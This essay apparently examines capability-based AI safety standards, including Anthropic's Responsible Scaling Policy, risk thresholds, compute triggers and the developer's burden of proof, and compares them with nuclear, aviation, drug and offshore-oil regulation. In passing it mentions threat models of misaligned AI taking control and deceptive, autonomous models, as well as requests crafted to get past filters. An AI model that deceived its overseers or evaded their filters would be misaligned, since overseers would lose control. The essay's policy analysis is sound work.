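# Capability-Based Safety Standards for AI and the Developer's Burden of Proof

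## Capability thresholds, residual risk and the burden of proof

Capability-based safety standards for artificial intelligence are rules that make a developer's precautions stricter as its models' abilities become more dangerous. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted policies of this kind, called frontier safety frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish them, according to Anthropic's (2026) review of its own policy. These standards are often combined with a second, logically independent idea, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before going ahead with a model, the developer would have to show that the risk remaining after all precautions is acceptable.

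### A model that might help a novice build a weapon

Anthropic had to deal with both ideas in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set a capability threshold for weapons, above which a model required stricter safeguards. As the company worded it at the time, a model would cross the threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, making or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After its evaluations, the company was not certain that Opus 4 could do this but had not ruled it out. The model clearly beat an earlier one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that its modelling suggested a user might be able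 to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under a stricter tier of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The tier is called AI Safety Level 3, after the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Software filters checked requests and answers in real time for a narrow class of weapons-related content. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal the model. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, and that it might loosen them if it concluded that the model fell short of the threshold.

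That decision involves three separate questions: what level of ability should trigger stricter rules, how much risk may remain once the safeguards are working, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Anthropic's policy defined its threshold by what a model could do. The stricter tier applied to a model that had reached the threshold, and also to one that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it, so doubt counted in favour of more protection. The policy was less clear about the remaining risk, for which it set no number. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version listed the safeguards that each level of capability would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Readers had to infer what "acceptable" meant from the list of safeguards.

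### Capability is not the same as risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and it depends only partly on a model's capabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also list how many malicious people there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. A capable model behind good filters and tight security may leave less residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) than a weaker model that anyone can download and alter.

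A risk threshold limits residual risk directly by setting the probability and severity of harm beyond which an activity is unacceptable. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have such limits and had defined their thresholds by capability instead.

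Koessler and colleagues would like risk thresholds and capability thresholds to work together. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk it will accept. It would then trace how a given ability could lead to deaths or damage, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk exceeds that limit. Koessler and colleagues would use the risk estimate to inform this choice but not to settle it, because the estimates rest on very little incident data and a great deal of expert judgement. A capability threshold set without this exercise may still be sensible, but nobody can say how much risk it allows, and a company's threshold for hacking may allow far more risk than its threshold for biology.

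### Burden of proof and standard of proof

In law, the burden of proof determines which side has to prove its case, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be, as the legal publisher Nolo explains. The side with the burden loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

Courts need such rules because they have to decide. The philosopher Lewis Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a judge cannot end a case with a "maybe". The accused either goes to prison or goes home. A company with a finished model is in much the same position. It can run more tests, but while they run it is either selling the model or withholding it.

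In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, and in many countries it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, a party need only show that its claim is more likely true than not. The same evidence can meet the civil standard but not the criminal one, which is why a civil court sometimes orders a person to pay compensation for sexual assault after a criminal court has acquitted them.

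Ross considers whether the harm from mistakes can justify the difference. William Blackstone, the English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, decision theory implies that a conviction requires about 90 per cent confidence in guilt. This calculation depends only on how bad each mistake is, so where allowing something dangerous is the worse mistake, permission requires more confidence that it is safe.

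### An invented example

Suppose that releasing a model brings society a benefit B and, with probability p, also causes a harm H. The expected gain is B − pH, which is positive only if p is below B/H. If B is 1 and H is 10,000 in the same units, that limit is 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented for illustration. Now suppose that the test results and expert opinions together are compatible with any p between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

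| True value of p | Expected harm (pH) | Net result of release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | gain of 0.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | loss of 9 |

If the developer bears the burden of proof, it must show that p is below 1 in 10,000. It cannot, because the evidence does not rule out a risk ten times as high, so the model stays unreleased. If a regulator must instead show that p is above 1 in 10,000, it cannot do so either, and the model is released. The burden of proof therefore decides the outcome even if the two sides agree on the evidence, the benefit, the harm and the limit.

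A decision-maker could average over the possibilities instead of relying on a burden of proof, as an economist might suggest, but only if somebody can say how likely each possibility is. If we consider only the two ends of the range, releasing the model when the high figure is true loses 9, and withholding it when the low figure is true forgoes 0.9. The first loss is ten times the second, the same as Blackstone's ratio, so release is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 10/11 (about 91 per cent) confident in the low figure. The relative size of the losses therefore sets a standard of proof, but it doesn't determine how confident the decision-maker should be. If one group of specialists thinks the evidence warrants 95 per cent confidence and another thinks it warrants 50, averaging only moves the dispute to the probabilities, and the burden of proof again decides it.

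Setting values for B and H also requires hard judgements. The people who gain from a model are often not the people it puts at risk, and someone has to measure a scientific advance and a mass poisoning in the same units. A developer that counts only its own revenue and possible losses will generally set a laxer limit than the public would, because a company can lose no more than it owns.

### Absolute and marginal risk

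Even p needs a definition, because it could mean either absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk from a developer's models, regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what other developers' models already cause.

Whether a model passes can depend on whether the standard measures absolute or marginal risk. Suppose the hypothetical limit is still 1 in 10,000, and a new model would lead to a catastrophe with probability 1 in 5,000. The model fails in absolute terms. But if rival products would give most of the same attackers the same help, so that withholding the model would lower the world's risk by only 1 in 50,000, its marginal risk is well below the limit and it passes.

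Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reports the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards in periodic Risk Reports. It may also argue from marginal risk. If it does so while industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. In that case, its board and a separate trust must also approve the report if the argument plays a major part in the decision.

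Marginal risk depends on the baseline used for comparison. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but they find the right baseline unclear. It could be a world without current AI systems, a world with competitors' systems, or a world that also includes the company's own earlier models. If the baseline also includes systems that rivals are expected to release, each company could justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will. Ten developers that each compare themselves with the other nine might all pass without anyone being answerable for their combined risk.

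### Computing power, capability and use as triggers

A tiered standard needs something to measure, and lawmakers first chose computing power rather than capability. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

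*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains the appeal of basing thresholds on training compute. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, the calculation takes little effort, and the firm that supplies the computers can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Such thresholds also spare small companies, because large amounts of compute are expensive. By Heim and Koessler's figures, reaching the European threshold would take about a thousand Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a year.

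Computing power is a crude guide to danger, and it gets cruder with time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Fine-tuning, a common refinement, usually adds only about 1 per cent to the training cost. A model can also gain ability by reasoning for longer or making many attempts when it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods, well under both legal thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed compute limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

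Heim and Koessler accept that the measure is imperfect, but argue that it should only pick out models for closer testing, and that the required safeguards should depend on the results. This works well for large models that turn out to be harmless, because testers can clear them, but less well for small but dangerous models, which never reach the testers.

Capability is more closely tied to harm than computing power is. A threshold based on a model's ability to help with a weapon applies however the developer built the model, and it places no extra duty on the developer of a large model that lacks the ability. But someone has to measure the ability, which is possible only once there is a model to test, and the results may be inconclusive. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but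 the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Capability thresholds also miss abilities that nobody thought to list, and they leave open who gets the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that rules based on computing power and on capability govern developers' conduct but do little to control who downstream may obtain the ability.

Thresholds based on use capture some of what the other two kinds miss, because the stakes rise with the number of people who rely on a model and with what they let it do. Heim and Koessler suggest the number of users as a complement to computing power. Anthropic now writes of "capability or usage" thresholds, one of which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and to deceive. A model might meet that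 description when it is used as an agent that helps to train its own successors, but not when it is used as a homework tutor. But nobody can count users before release, and the number of users is the wrong measure for biological risks, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

Koessler and colleagues would use computing power to identify which models deserve scrutiny and capability to determine when stricter safeguards begin. They would give risk estimates a larger role if those estimates become reliable.

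### Four views of who must prove what

The first view is that safeguards should increase with capability, usually through an if-then commitment. The developer commits to having specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability, and to delaying if it lacks them. The second, affirmative safety, is that a developer must present positive evidence that risk is below a set threshold, typically in a structured argument called a safety case, and that a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. The third is that no developer can meet this burden alone, because the total risk also depends on its competitors, so the obligation must bind them all jointly. The fourth is that the burden falls on those who want to restrict AI, and that developers may proceed until someone shows a restriction is justified.

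## How other industries set acceptable risk and make firms prove it

The case for affirmative safety rests partly on precedent. Wasil and colleagues argue that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, the developer or manufacturer already has to show that risk is below an acceptable level. This is broadly true, but industries differ greatly in what they accept as proof. Some regulators rely on probabilities, others on clinical trials or lists of containment measures. Even regulators with a well-known numerical threshold rarely decide on that number alone.

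| Regime | What the firm must show | Who judges | Limit | If the firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biosafety (US) | Containment suited to the organism | The institution's own committee, plus federal inspectors for the most dangerous organisms | No number | The work stops |
| Nuclear power (US) | Adequate protection of the public | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Benchmarks of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release per 100,000 | No licence, or changes to the plant |
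| Airliners (US) | No catastrophe from a single failure, and almost none from combinations | Federal Aviation Administration, partly through the manufacturer's staff | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | No type certificate |
| Medicines (US) | Safety and, since 1962, efficacy | Food and Drug Administration | No number; benefits must outweigh risks | No sale |
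| Offshore oil (UK) | Control of major hazards, with risk as low as reasonably practicable | Offshore Major Accident Regulator | A worker's risk of death no higher than about 1 in 1,000 a year | No operation |

### Laboratory biosafety

The standard US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, describes four levels of containment. Level 1 is for well-understood microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, and staff can work with them on an open bench. Level 2 is for human pathogens of moderate hazard. Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. At this level, air flows into the lab and staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors. Level 4 is for agents like Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply.

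The laboratory assesses the organism and the planned procedures, since growing large volumes or creating a fine spray can call for extra precautions, and then adopts the matching package without having to calculate the probability of an escape. Experts decided how much risk was acceptable when they wrote the package, but they did not express it as a number. Anthropic's first scaling policy also built a judgment about acceptable risk into its requirements without giving a number.

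The manual is advisory, but institutions that take federal money for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee review the work. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms must also register with a federal programme and admit its inspectors. The programme can shut these laboratories down. In 2019 it halted research at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick because the institute could not show that it was decontaminating its wastewater properly.

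Containment by level works only if people know what they are containing. In 2014, staff in a high-containment laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention treated anthrax bacteria with a method that did not reliably kill them, then passed the samples to less protected laboratories, which followed the correct rules for dead bacteria. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none fell ill. Doctors have usually seen the disease a pathogen causes before anyone assigns it a level, but a new AI model has no such record, so its developer has to classify it from tests.

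### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines acceptable risk by comparison with the other risks people face. Its work on safety goals began with the recommendations of the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and led to a policy statement in 1986 (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). According to *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990), the purpose was to define an acceptable level of radiological risk and so raise public confidence in nuclear plants.

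*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes two safety goals for nuclear plants. A plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives help define these goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the prompt-death risk that Americans generally face. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. NRC staff have put the general risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first objective comes to about 5 in 10 million a year.

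Calculating such a figure for a real plant takes a great deal of modelling, because it depends on wind, evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore uses two stand-ins that are easier to compute. For the cancer objective, it uses core damage frequency, which is how often an accident would overheat and severely damage the fuel. For the prompt-death objective, it uses large early release frequency, which is how often radioactive material would escape before people nearby could be protected. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, gives the benchmarks as 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. In a fleet of 100 reactors, the core damage benchmark would mean one damaged core per century on average.

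Analysts reach these figures through probabilistic risk assessment, in which they identify what can go wrong and estimate how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They begin with an initiating event, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the grid, and estimate how often it occurs. They then draw an event tree, which branches at each system that should respond, depending on whether it works or fails. To estimate the probability that a system fails, they break it down into pumps, valves, switches and operator actions, and combine the failure rates of these parts. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along one path through the tree gives the frequency of that accident sequence. Adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core gives the core damage frequency.

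An example with invented figures shows the method and its main pitfall, which is treating failures as independent when they are not. A plant loses outside power once in 20 years. Each of its two backup generators fails to start 1 time in 50, and 1 time in 10 the crew cannot restore power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, both fail 1 time in 2,500, and this sequence damages the core about 2 times in a million years (0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1). If a single cause, such as contaminated fuel, also stops both generators 1 time in 500, the frequency rises sixfold to about 12 times in a million years, although each generator is almost as reliable as before. If the containment building then fails 1 time in 10, the sequence causes a large release about 1.2 times in a million years.

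Reactor risk studies have been more useful for the specific weaknesses they found than for their estimates of total risk. The first full study of US reactors, in 1975, showed that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the large break designers had prepared for. It also drew attention to human error and to single causes that disable several backups at once. Later studies identified the loss of all electrical power as a major danger, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand it for a specified time.

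The benchmarks have limited legal force. Travers notes that the policy statement "was not a regulation", although Wasil and colleagues write that reactor designs "must show" a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 years. The statement mainly influenced how the NRC decides whether to order improvements to existing plants. The legal standard is adequate protection of the public, and Siu and colleagues stress that a risk estimate is never the sole basis for a decision. The NRC also considers whether the plant complies with existing rules, has sufficient safety margins and has several independent layers of defence.

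The Fukushima accident in 2011 gave critics two reasons to distrust the calculations. By then, commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had destroyed five cores. That is roughly one per 3,000 reactor-years, three times the US benchmark, and many operators' estimates for their own plants were far below the benchmark. Critics also pointed out that risk assessments had not predicted the sequence of events at Fukushima.

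Siu and colleagues reply that the simple count treats all reactors as interchangeable. The record of a Soviet reactor of the 1980s is weak evidence about an American one whose owner has since fixed the weaknesses that earlier studies found. This is a fair objection to the count, but a weaker answer to the complaint about missing scenarios. Siu and colleagues accept that modelling thousands of sequences narrows the gaps in analysts' knowledge but does not close them. Some gaps also have little to do with ignorance, and an event tree cannot make up for a hazard that its owner would rather leave out. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

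Nuclear plant owners do much of this analysis themselves. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC required owners to calculate accident probabilities but set no minimum standards for these calculations, and that the results were too optimistic. The NRC has since endorsed industry standards and peer review for these studies. It also keeps its own risk models of every operating US power reactor, which it can use to check owners' results.

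The US rules are becoming more flexible. A new licensing route called Part 53 took effect in April 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants must demonstrate an appropriate level of safety using risk measures that the NRC finds acceptable. For most accidents they may not rely on a single engineered feature, human action or procedure. The Breakthrough Institute complains in *Part 53* that the rule never defines "safe enough", leaving applicants unsure what they must prove. In July the NRC proposed a further overhaul, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The NRC has the best-developed risk numbers of any industry's regulator, but it is still revising how applicants should use them after seventy years of commercial reactors.

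Proof of safety matters more because a nuclear company could not pay for the worst accident. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, as Kierans and colleagues describe. The cap speeds compensation but does not limit the damage an accident causes.

### Civil aviation

Aviation's best-known risk limits apply to each way an aircraft's systems can fail, rather than to the aircraft as a whole. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ranks these "failure conditions" by severity and sets stricter limits for more severe ones. A major failure, which makes it noticeably harder for the crew to cope, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a hazardous failure, which may kill a small number of people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. For a catastrophic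 failure, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, it is about once in a billion.

The figure of one per billion flight hours came from a rough estimate made in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. This gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all such failures. Checking the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

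Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead install redundant units and calculate how often all of them would fail together. Engineers can measure a failure rate of about once in 30,000 hours in the workshop and in service. If two independent units each fail at that rate, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation depends on independence, so manufacturers also have to check for anything that could disable both units, such as a fire, a leak or a shared design error.

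The FAA requires more than a probability calculation. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. There are narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or that would matter only in extremely rare conditions. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The figure applies only to hazards that can be controlled statistically, and the FAA says it is not a target accident rate.

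Where the FAA cannot calculate a meaningful probability, it uses another kind of rule. For some evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests, because emergency evacuations vary too much for the agency to define scenarios for calculating the risk. Complex electronics and software raise a similar problem, because design errors do not cause failures at a measurable rate, as wear does in a pump. For these systems the FAA also relies on development assurance, which is disciplined checking of the requirements, the design and the finished system. This gives some support to capability-based AI rules, which also specify safeguards when nobody can calculate the remaining risk.

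According to the FAA, the probability values have stayed the same since Concorde because aircraft built under the method as a whole have proved acceptably safe in service. A rough guess was enough at first because the industry could later count crashes and correct its practice.

### Medicines

Drug regulation shows most clearly how much depends on whether the rules allow or block a sale when evidence of safety is missing. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 Americans. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and had to keep requesting more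 to keep the application from taking effect. Meanwhile, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object. That year, Congress required companies to present "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. A company can still begin testing a drug on people without explicit approval, 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA orders it to wait.

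The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits for the patients who would take it, rather than setting a maximum probability of death. A cancer treatment may therefore have side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Trials typically move from small groups to larger ones, which limits how many people are harmed if a drug proves dangerous, but they are still too small to find rare dangers. If a drug kills 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such death. The FDA therefore continues to collect reports of harm after approval and can withdraw a drug.

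Medicines complicate Wasil and colleagues' claim that good risk management in high-risk industries depends on understanding how a system works. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A well-run trial can replace that understanding when the harm appears in one patient at a time, appears soon enough to observe, and stops when the trial stops. Harm from a released pathogen or a stolen model does not meet those conditions. The approval process also delays drugs that turn out to be good, a drawback that opponents of similar rules for AI emphasise.

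### Offshore oil and the British idea of tolerable risk

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed one of its safety valves. Gas escaped and exploded, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that complying with detailed rules was not enough. He recommended that each operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the risks of a major accident on its own installation.

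Regulations adopted in 1992 made safety cases compulsory, and a later version remains in force. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must review the case at least every five years and revise it when circumstances change materially. The operator remains responsible for safety after the regulator accepts the case, and inspectors can stop the work or prosecute if the platform proves unsafe.

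The case must show that the operator has made risk "as low as reasonably practicable". English courts gave this phrase its meaning in a 1949 mining case. A firm must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 explicitly puts the burden of proof on an accused employer, who must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

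The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set upper and lower limits for this rule in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year is generally intolerable for a worker. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups, and the regulator will not usually press for further reductions. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the firm has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. For an accident that could kill 50 or more people, the Executive suggested a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

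Suppose 100 people work on a platform and each faces a 1 in 2,000 risk of death per year, which is half the limit. A new fire wall would halve that risk, saving an average of 0.025 lives a year, or half a life over 20 years. If the value of preventing one death is £2 million, the wall is worth £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the wall at a price of £1.5 million, but the British rule would probably require it, because the cost exceeds the benefit by only half. The operator could refuse if the wall cost £100 million. The law doesn't set a ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so firms and inspectors argue about the cases in between.

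Under a fixed risk threshold, a developer that had shown its risk to be just below the limit would have no further duty, even if another safeguard cost almost nothing. The British rule would still require that safeguard. The rule can also be applied when the total risk is uncertain, since it may be easier to show that a filter blocks many dangerous requests at little cost than to calculate the probability of a catastrophe with the filter in place.

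### When the firm's proof was worthless

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before.

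Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had been the best chance to catch the flaw and that the people responsible had wasted it. Most of them assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed the work over. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without reading the key reports. Haddon-Cave also criticised the spread of long, bureaucratic safety cases that nobody used, and wanted shorter ones written by the people who operated the equipment.

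A long record without disaster has misled engineers before. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke up in 1986 after earlier flights had returned with damaged seals. Feynman argued that surviving an unexpected fault once does not guarantee surviving it again unless engineers understand it completely.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. FAA rules prohibited any single failure from causing a catastrophe. The prohibition did not apply to MCAS because Boeing had classified an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" only in an extreme manoeuvre, both less severe than "catastrophic".

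Boeing based that classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off, which both crews faced all at once. The FAA's one-in-a-billion figure was sound, but Boeing never had to meet it because it had put the failure in the wrong category.

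The FAA was poorly placed to notice. American law lets it delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and it had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing's. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development without making sure that all the relevant FAA specialists knew. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess Boeing's proposals independently. Some delegation is unavoidable, since no agency can employ enough engineers to repeat all of a manufacturer's work, but somebody at the agency has to know enough to recognise which work it should keep. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, and the FAA's current guidance emphasises clearly documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots must respond to them.

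### What AI has and what it lacks

Specialists disagree about how far these methods apply to AI. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would transfer the controls of safety-critical industries with minor changes, and another that has found aviation's hazard-analysis tools useful for machine learning only with continuous monitoring after release. Kierans and colleagues favour a third group, which would match each method to the kind of harm it handles best. The match depends largely on failure statistics, known physics, separable components and an expert regulator, all of which the older regimes could rely on.

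AI developers have plenty of data on ordinary failures, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request or an agent breaks a rule, much as an airline records how often a pump fails. They have no comparable record of catastrophes. Their data also go out of date quickly. Siu and colleagues' objection to counting reactor accidents applies more strongly to AI, because a company may replace a model within months and the new one may behave differently. Attackers make matters worse because they will keep searching for a request that gets past every filter, whereas a generator's failure isn't deliberately timed for when its backup is broken.

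Nuclear engineers can use known physics to calculate how long a core will take to overheat when the pumps stop, but AI developers have no equivalent theory for predicting what a model will do in a situation nobody has tested. They lack one even though they can read every number inside a model and repeat a computation exactly, which is better access than anyone has to the inside of a running reactor. Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The field has advanced since then, but it has not produced a theory that can make these predictions. Trials could partly make up for this, as they do for medicines, when harms appear quickly and in one user at a time.

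A developer can separately test and improve each safeguard around a model, such as request filters, limits on who gets access and the security of the weights, much as a laboratory can test its doors and airflow. The model itself hardly divides into parts with their own failure rates. The same network that helps a student with biology may help someone make a weapon, and training that changes one ability can change others. Even the outer safeguards may share a weakness. If one cleverly worded request can defeat both the filter and the model's training to refuse, multiplying their failure rates will make the combination look far safer than it is.

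AI lags furthest behind other industries in having an expert regulator. Government institutes now test some frontier models, and their staff include capable researchers. But Kierans and colleagues observe that verifying safety still falls largely to developers or to evaluators under contract to them. No AI regulator has what the NRC has had for decades: its own risk model of every plant, inspectors with access, and the power to refuse a licence. Governments could build such a regulator with money, people and law, without needing a scientific discovery, but they would also have to maintain it. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reported in 2026 that the NRC was losing staff faster than usual and that the White House had proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced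 by interns and fellows".

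## The view that safeguards should rise with capability

A developer can decide in advance how it will respond if a model turns out to be dangerous, even with no past AI catastrophes to learn from and no theory that predicts what its models will do. In an if-then commitment, the developer states that if a model has a certain capability, it will put particular safeguards in place, and that it will delay the model if those safeguards are missing. To keep the commitment, the developer has to recognise the capability and build the safeguards, but it does not have to calculate the probability of a disaster.

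### The designers' case

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR (then known as ARC Evals), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy that sets out which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained how it works in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

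Much of the appeal of such a policy is that it costs developers little while their models are weak. A model with none of the listed capabilities requires no additional safeguards, so its developer pays for little beyond testing.

Tying safeguards to capability also makes agreement easier. METR wanted to win over both people who favoured a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups disagree about when a model will be able to coach a terrorist, or whether one ever will, but they can agree on what a company should do if a model can. The first group expects that serious safeguards will be needed soon, while the second expects companies to spend a modest amount on tests. Karnofsky, who was among the worried, wrote in 2023 that he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he put the chance of misaligned AI ending up in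 control above 10 per cent if advanced systems arrived soon. He supported the policies because he thought far more people would accept a conditional pause than an immediate one.

The third argument is that publicly tying its next model to a set of safeguards gives a developer a reason to start building them early. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to step up hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the stricter standard in time. He hoped that companies would compete on safeguards, since a company without them could not release a powerful model.

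METR saw voluntary promises as practice for regulation and did not expect them to contain the risk. Companies would find out which tests and protections worked, outsiders would criticise the results, and governments could then hire the people who had done the work. METR expected outsiders to want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

Optimists and pessimists agree less than they appear to. METR itself made the argument conditional on sufficiently accurate evaluations. Two people who accept the same trigger can still disagree about how close a particular model is to it, and the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

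### From threat model to delay

Karnofsky's main example is a model that helps a novice build a chemical or biological weapon. The developer begins with a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and fewer still want to. An expert could probably coach a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video, so a model that could replace the expert would remove one of the main obstacles. From this account, the developer can see which ability matters and what else might block the attack, such as controls on the sale of synthetic DNA.

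Karnofsky then sets a threshold, which he calls a tripwire. He imagines an attacker with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

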